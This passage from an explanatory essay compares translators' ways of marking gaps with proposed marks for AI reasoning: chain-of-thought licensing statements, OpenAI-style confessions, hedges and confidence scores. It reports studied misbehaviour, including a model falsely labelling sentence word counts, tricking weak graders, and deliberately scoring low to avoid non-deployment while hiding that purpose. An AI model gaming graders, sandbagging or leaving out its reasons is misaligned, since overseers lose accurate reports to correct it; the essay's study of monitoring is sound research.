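Interpreters also have to be as unobtrusive as possible, so they cannot stop for every shade of meaning. The codes describe good practice, but courts do not always get it. The model guide in Alaska Court System's *Court Interpretation* cites research showing that courts often rely on bilingual people with no special training in court interpreting.

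Conference interpreters have more freedom than court interpreters. According to a glossary from U.S. Courts, they often make "necessary adjustments to the speech". This fits Vermeer's view that a translation's purpose should decide its method. A conference audience wants to follow an argument, whereas jurors have to weigh the speaker's words as evidence.

### Translating back

Interpreters and annotators can only mark problems they notice. Researchers who use questionnaires in several languages look for the others with back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin described in an influential 1970 paper. The usual procedure has four steps:

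1. One translator turns the English questionnaire into, say, Spanish.
2. A second translator, who has not seen the original, turns the Spanish back into English.
3. The researchers compare the two English versions.
4. Where the meaning differs, they find out which translator caused the difference, correct the Spanish if necessary, and repeat the process.

This gives researchers who know no Spanish some idea of what the Spanish version asks. It is good at catching definite errors, such as a missing "not", "four weeks" changed to "four days", or a skipped question. Medical researchers use it for questionnaires about symptoms and quality of life, because a mistranslated question could make patients in one country look healthier than those in another.

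But a translation can pass this test and still be wrong. An early version of the SF-36, a widely used health questionnaire, asks how often people have felt "downhearted and blue". If the first translator used the ordinary word for the colour, the second would probably translate it back as "blue". The two English versions would match, but the mention of a colour would confuse patients.

Brislin gave several reasons why a back-translation that matches the original can mislead. The translators may share a rule for words that are not equivalent. If both have learned that *amigo* means "friend", then "friend" will come back as "friend" even if Spanish and English speakers use these words for different kinds of relationship. A skilled back-translator may also turn a badly written translation into good English. And if the first translator keeps the English sentence structure, the result is easy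 to translate back but may be hard for people who speak only Spanish to understand.

The test can also count against a good translation. The SF-36 includes a question about trouble walking one block. French cities do not have standard blocks, so the French version uses roughly a hundred metres instead. A back-translation would show this as a discrepancy, although the change makes the question more useful to French patients. The Spanish version keeps the block and adds a gloss in brackets, "about 100 metres".

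Denamganaï proved that the two models in a natural language autoencoder could swap the meanings of words without affecting the score. This is an extreme version of the *amigo* problem. Medical researchers deal with that problem by asking a few patients to explain in their own words what each question in the translated questionnaire means, a check that does not depend on either translator.

### Objections to marking gaps

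Notes interrupt the reader. Samuel Johnson, who annotated Shakespeare, called them "necessary evils" in 1765 and complained that "the mind is refrigerated by interruption". He advised people new to Shakespeare to read a play through before looking at any notes. Nabokov, by contrast, wanted "footnotes reaching up like skyscrapers", but many readers would skip them. Those readers could still be misled, even though the notes may protect the translator from criticism.

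Marking additions can also make translators careless. The Bishops' Bible of 1568 put its additions in a different type. Scrivener thought its translators paraphrased too freely, and that the change of type tended to hide the damage from the translators themselves. They may have felt that they no longer had to justify an addition once they had marked it.

Notes are also selective. None of the translators Nabokov checked mentioned Pushkin's borrowing from Chénier, because none had noticed it. If Berman was right that translators are mostly unaware of their own habits, they can't write notes about most of those habits.

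Annotators also have opinions about what readers should think. A note on Exodus 1:19 in the Geneva Bible approved of the Hebrew midwives' disobeying Pharaoh's order to kill newborn boys. King James objected to the idea that subjects could lawfully disobey a king, and such notes were one reason he wanted a new translation.

Selective marking matters most when readers assume that unmarked text is reliable, because a translation with some marks could then mislead them more than one with none. Carson addresses this by explaining which gaps the brackets don't mark, so that readers know how much to infer from a line without brackets.

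### Four kinds of gap

Different gaps call for different remedies, so it matters whether a reader can tell them apart.

| Gap | What has happened | How people mark it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing survives at that point in the source, or nothing was ever there | Dots in square brackets, or "vac." for an empty space | Another copy of the source |
| Uncertain | Something is there, but the translator is not sure what it is or what it means | Dots under letters, a second meaning in the margin, or a request for clarification | More evidence, or a question to the speaker |
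| Supplied | The translator or editor has added something that is not in the source | Italics, or letters in square brackets | The reasons for the addition |
| Untranslatable | The translator understands the source, but the reader's language has no match | The original word with a gloss | A longer explanation |

Translators certainly added the words "the brother of", but it is uncertain whether those words ever belonged in the passage. Italics can show only that they were added. Editors of ancient texts can also mark their doubt. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration* (2026), part of a standard for encoding such texts, lists a separate sign, [?abc], for a restoration the editor is unsure about.

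Uncertainty about what is written also differs from uncertainty about what it means. A University of Waterloo handout on Greek inscriptions uses capitals for letters that are clear but make no sense. Similarly, the King James translators could read the Hebrew word "behemoth" but did not know which animal it named.

Carson uses the same bracket for a hole in the papyrus and for letters that nobody can quite read. The difference hardly matters to someone reading Sappho for pleasure, but a scholar hoping to recover another word needs to know it, because someone may yet decipher faint letters but not missing ones.

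None of the four covers something that a translator understood and could have translated but left out. Deutsch's version of *Onegin* omitted the girl's white skin, although English has words for it. Writers who shorten a quotation can mark the cut with three dots, and the court codes forbid interpreters to make such cuts. Literary translators seldom mark their cuts, so readers usually find out only when someone compares the translation with the original.

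## How could a rendering of model reasoning mark its own gaps?

Translators can mark a gap because they have read the original and noticed that something is missing. Researchers have proposed or built similar marks for renderings of model reasoning, though some rely on the model to detect its own gaps.

| Device | What it marks | Nearest human convention | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing statement | Links in the evidence that nobody has tested | A translator's preface | A proposal with a worked example |
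| Confession | Instructions the model did not follow | An interpreter's correction to the court record | On models only |
| Hedge or confidence score | Claims that may be wrong | A second meaning in the margin | On people |
| Original beside the rendering | Nothing, but readers can look for gaps themselves | A facing page | On people, with a puzzle |
| Support mark on each claim | How much evidence backs the claim | An editor's sign for a doubtful restoration | The evidence behind it on models, the marks not at all |

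### Stating what the evidence covers

Li and colleagues, whose jury of AI models accepted many wrong security analyses, want researchers to attach a short "licensing statement" to any claim about overseeing a model through its chain of thought. "Licensing" here means what the evidence permits people to conclude. Researchers would name the property claimed, such as faithfulness or monitorability, and the material examined, such as raw chains of thought or summaries. They would then label each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or only assumed.

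A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs. It is not licensed if any of those links is unsupported, and a link counts as unsupported if its tests were inconclusive. If no link is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should include a way to test each assumption.

In an invented case, a city council uses an open model to rank housing repair requests as urgent or routine. Staff read the model's chains of thought to catch rankings that depend on how angry the tenant sounds. They also want to quote the chains when tenants ask the reason for a ranking.

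| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Properties claimed | Monitorability: staff can tell when an angry tone changed the ranking. Faithfulness: the chain gives the real reasons for it |
| Scope | One model and 50 requests, each in a calm and an angry version. The tone changed the ranking of 20 |
| Material examined | Raw chains of thought for the angry versions |
| Comparison | Other staff, who saw the requests and rankings but no chains |
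| Computation → chain | Unsupported. Of the 20 chains behind changed rankings, 12 do not mention the tone |
| Chain → ranking | Assumed. To test it, edit the reasons in the chain and see whether the ranking changes |
| Chain and ranking → staff | Supported. Staff judged 43 of 50 cases correctly with the chains and 27 without them |
| Licensed | Using the chains to pick out requests like these for a second look |
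| Conditionally licensed | Assuming that the ranking depends on the reasons in the chain |
| Not licensed | Quoting the chain to a tenant as the reason for the ranking |

Staff can catch a ranking swayed by tone even when the chain doesn't mention the tone, because rating a dripping tap as urgent for no good reason looks odd. But an official who heard only that staff were right in 43 of 50 cases might conclude that the chains were faithful and start quoting them. The statement is useful mainly because it prevents that mistake.

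A short statement can still leave out something important. In Li and colleagues' own example, based on their study of hints, the short version marks the link to the monitor as supported. Only the longer version in their appendix adds that the final answers alone would have been enough to judge those cases.

Like a preface, the statement describes a type of text rather than a particular one, so council staff learn from it that chains often omit the tone, but not whether the chain in front of them does.

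### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report on a single answer. After the model has answered, a further message asks it for a "confession" with three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
2. an assessment of whether it followed each one
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

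During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the required word counts and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

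Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than fooling the second judge as well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating earns more reward on average. But a model that has cheated can simply point to how it did so. If an honest confession convinces the second judge more than half the time, and a dishonest one fools it half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward.

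An experiment by OpenAI supports this. The researchers rewarded both answers and confessions using the same weak judge, which was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tried it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a quarter of all responses, for instance, it would have failed to confess in about 18% of the cases where it misbehaved.

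Almost all of these misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was rarely being deceptive, but confessions still tend to leave out the gaps it doesn't know about. Barak and colleagues' argument also depends on the model knowing that it cheated.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a failed instruction and less likely to write only that it was unsure. This improvement could come from the model reporting more thoroughly rather than more honestly.

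Results got worse on one test, in which the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that the purpose was to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline. An overseer would probably care more about the purpose than about the wrong answers, and this omission resembles the missing hints in chains of thought.

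Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors that usually read chains of thought. In many cases the monitors did worse with a confession than with the chain, though confessions sometimes helped. The tests were a poor match because many concerned the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. A confession also has a fixed form, so it may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they would become more useful if models came to write down less of their reasoning.

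### Hedges and confidence scores

The most common mark is the notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, point out that the major platforms all carry such warnings, and that people still often accept wrong answers uncritically. Bayes' rule shows how little a warning like this can tell them:

odds that a marked claim is wrong = odds that any claim is wrong × (share of wrong claims marked ÷ share of right claims marked)

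A warning that appears on every claim doesn't change the odds that any particular claim is wrong. A warning is informative only if it appears on a larger share of wrong claims than of right ones.

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…" can reduce reliance more selectively. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this first-person wording made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal version was less effective.

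Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the AI model GPT-4.1 picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the model picked. They showed the recordings to 210 people, who judged each move from the describer's position. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

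| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges the researchers put on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

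The researchers knew the answers, so they could hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. These hedges worked very well, but no real system could place them this way. For the fourth group, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge with the same wording whenever the probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. With these hedges, people were no longer significantly better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone.

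The formula explains why. Of the 42 moves picked out by the model's uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were about 64% of all the moves. The odds of an error were therefore only about 1.3 times as high for a hedged move as for moves overall. The hedges also did harm, since people accepted only 49% of the right moves when they were hedged, compared with 87% of the same moves without a hedge.

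Carson warned readers that a line without brackets could still be incomplete. There is a slight sign of that problem here, because people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's hedges missed, up from 56%. But that difference could easily be chance, and acceptance of unmarked errors fell with the researchers' hedges.

Villavicencio and colleagues varied how much text each mark covered. They asked 192 people medical questions and gave them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no scores.

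None of the marks made people significantly more accurate. With shaded words, people agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% without marks. With a score for each step, they opened fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. The researchers suggest that the scores were clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the model, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. If marks lead an overseer to check less because the rendering seems already checked, the overseer is worse off than with no marks.

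Readers may also disagree about what a mark means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that people take the same phrase to express a higher likelihood when the event is common. Numbers can be ambiguous too. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence scores. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the model had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to verify it themselves.

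Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people one chatbot reply each, with a confidence mark, links to sources or neither. Some replies were wrong, such as one that advised watering a snake plant every day. Trust differed only slightly by type of mark, and the differences disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. These results average over high- and low-confidence marks, so they don't measure how much a low-confidence mark reduces trust.

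### The original beside the rendering

In the puzzle experiment, people who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves, although the model's message was as uninformative as before. They could spot a mistake even if the model did not know where it had gone wrong. The exact descriptions helped in a similar way by letting people compare the piece the model had picked with the one they wanted, much as researchers compare a back-translation with the original questionnaire.

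A reader can check a board with four blocks at a glance, but a chain of thought may take an hour to read, and raw activations mean nothing to a reader without interpretation. An overseer's situation is closer to that of someone using a chatbot that cites sources. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, and another in which people often didn't open the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. A link to the full chain of thought might likewise raise the trust of an overseer who never opens it.

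Showing only the relevant part of the original would probably help. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people used sources more when the evidence appeared within the page. A summary of a chain of thought could let the reader open the passage each sentence is based on. In the refund example, a reader who opened the passage for the claim that the table stores refunds as positive numbers would see "probably" and "I haven't looked". A sentence with no passage to open would stand out as an addition. Omissions would be harder to see unless the page also showed which parts of the chain the summary had left out.

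### Marking each claim by its support

When a verbalizer has described activations, overseers can't use the original in this way, but researchers can mark how much evidence supports each claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already consider whether a claim recurs at neighbouring tokens and whether a second method agrees with it when they read descriptions.

One of their examples shows what the marks could look like. Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete the couplet. The verbalizer described the model's activation at the end of that line in five short passages.

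| Claim | How often it appears | Second method | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poem will involve a rabbit | In all five passages | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and adjusting the activation to match, changed the rhyme about half the time | Supported by experiment |
| The text is playful verse | In all five passages | The reader can check the poem | Supported by the text |
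| Someone is wearing a white jacket | In one passage | The line is not in the poem | Contradicted by the text |

A second method can be as simple as changing the prompt. In one of the conversations where Opus 4.6 switched into Russian, the researchers changed the word "vodka" in the user's message, an obvious possible cause, to "champagne". The model still replied in Russian. The descriptions had also mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch.

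Unlike a confidence score, these marks record a check that other people can repeat. Recurrence is the weaker of the two checks because the same verbalizer writes every description and can make the same mistake at several tokens. The marks should therefore show which check a claim has passed. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" would hide that, just as the King James Bible hid the difference between words the translators supplied and words from doubtful manuscripts by printing both in italics.

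Too many marks would produce Carson's "blizzard". *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the marks easier to use. It groups the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and shows why each may be unreliable and what the reader could do about it. In a small test with 18 people who had limited time, it made checking an answer more efficient and less tiring than ordinary confidence marks did. A ranking can mislead if it puts a serious error near the bottom, but a ranked list of things to check still seems more useful to a tired overseer than a page of coloured text.

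### Does a model know what it left out?

A model might write, "This explanation may not capture all of my reasoning." That is almost certainly true, but it may be as unconnected to the model's computation as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Careful people often end explanations this way, and a model can learn to imitate them without detecting any particular omission.

Evidence is mixed on how well models can identify their own gaps. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites research showing that models can largely identify the questions they can answer but only partly identify the ones they can't. Poelitz and colleagues found that three OpenAI models became more uncertain in the puzzle when the instructions were vague. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose sharply, from 19% to 50% in one comparison, but uncertainty hardly changed. The models often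 switched to a lookalike, with about the same confidence they had had in the right piece.

The models also seldom asked for clarification, as a court interpreter must when a statement is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Newer models may ask more often.

Knowing what influenced a decision is a different ability. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a study in which researchers trained models to compare options using randomly assigned weights for each feature. When the researchers separately asked the models how much each feature counted, the answers correlated at about 0.5 with the true weights. After the researchers trained the models on accurate reports, the correlation rose to about 0.75. Squared, these correlations mean that the reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights before this training and a little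 over half after it.

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But training may also have taught them a fact about their own preferences, which they then recalled without observing how they made each decision. A model like that could report a stable habit correctly and still miss an unusual influence on one answer.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe themselves consistently, but that their descriptions fit other models about as well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which models seemed to have an advantage in reporting on themselves, but similarity between models explained most of that advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also covers a more positive experiment, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour, and concludes that the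 evidence for special access to their own states is mixed.

Barak and colleagues hope that a confessing model has such access, because it can draw on the activations behind its answer. They have not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own conduct than on another model's. If it does not, a separate model could write the report just as well.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people, too, often can't observe what shaped their judgments and fall back on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Someone may correctly list everything they considered and still be wrong about why they made their choice. The model whose confessions covered its wrong answers but not the reason for them left a gap of this kind.

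A summarizer is better placed than a verbalizer to mark its gaps because it has the whole chain of thought, while a verbalizer has only the activation and can't identify what the activation failed to record. If a summarizer lists what it cut, anyone with the chain can check the list, but none of these experiments tested that.

Rewarding models for admitting gaps could make the admissions less informative. OpenAI's reward model gives credit for mentioning uncertainties, which could encourage a model to list doubts unrelated to its answer. The experiment with the weak judge is somewhat reassuring, but it tested word counts, where a judge can confirm an admission once the model has pointed to the error. It is much harder to check whether an unmentioned influence affected the answer, so a model could safely admit to that possibility every time, making the admission another blanket warning.

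Researchers could adapt the hint experiments to test for this. They would ask the model what its explanation had left out, and check how often it named the hint when the hint had changed its answer. They would also count how often it said a hint had influenced it when there was no hint, or when the hint had made no difference. If the two rates were about the same, readers could ignore the disclaimer.
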